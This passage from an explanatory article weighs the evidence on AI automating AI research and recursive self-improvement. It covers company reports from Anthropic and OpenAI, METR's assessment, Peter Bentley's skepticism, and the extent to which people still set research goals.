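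The best argument on this side is that research is mostly routine work. Anthropic points out that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, people make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI is already good at all of this. Models may also acquire judgement, as they have acquired other skills they once lacked. Anthropic sees an early sign of this in its next-step test, and one OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead in ideas for long. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but wasn't confident of that conclusion.

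Forecasters have also been too cautious lately. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

In *The Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, called it a myth that a program able to modify itself will make itself superintelligent. He argued that intelligence grows only when something provides challenges for it to meet, and that designs take longer to test as they become more complex.

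The companies' experience gives him some support. OpenAI's agents are poor at building the environments that would provide new challenges, and human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. But AI can take over some of that review. Anthropic found that an automatic Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that caused past failures of its website.

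One problem with Todd's extrapolation is that it follows the share of work at level 4, which could reach 100% while the share at level 5 stayed at zero. A company in that position would do research very quickly, but people would still decide what to work on. Anthropic thinks the evidence currently points to this outcome, and it considers a stall unlikely.

Better evidence may be slow to arrive. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. All the internal figures from Anthropic and OpenAI in this dispute come from such releases, including the data METR examined.

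### Faster design or no design

Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its own successor, which is Good's idea of a machine that designs a better one. OpenAI uses the term more broadly, for AI speeding up the development of later AI systems. Both differ from the idea that intelligence needs no designer. If Claude chose the training data, wrote the learning rule, built the practice tasks and set the scores for the next Claude, the new model would be designed as carefully as the old one, but by Claude instead of people.

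People are still involved in building AI systems. AI writes most of the code, monitors the training runs and makes some of the smaller decisions, while OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system. Agents that fix a crashed training run in two hours instead of three days help finish the next model sooner, but a person has already decided what that model should learn.

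The self-rewriting programs and the walkers in *POET* had more freedom in one respect, because nobody chose their next change or obstacle course, but they achieved far less. An AI company could try giving a frontier model the same freedom, with a large budget and no assigned goal, as Qu and colleagues did with a small model for 29 hours. The experiment would be expensive and its product unpredictable, so a company that has to sell the result has good reason to keep choosing the goals itself.
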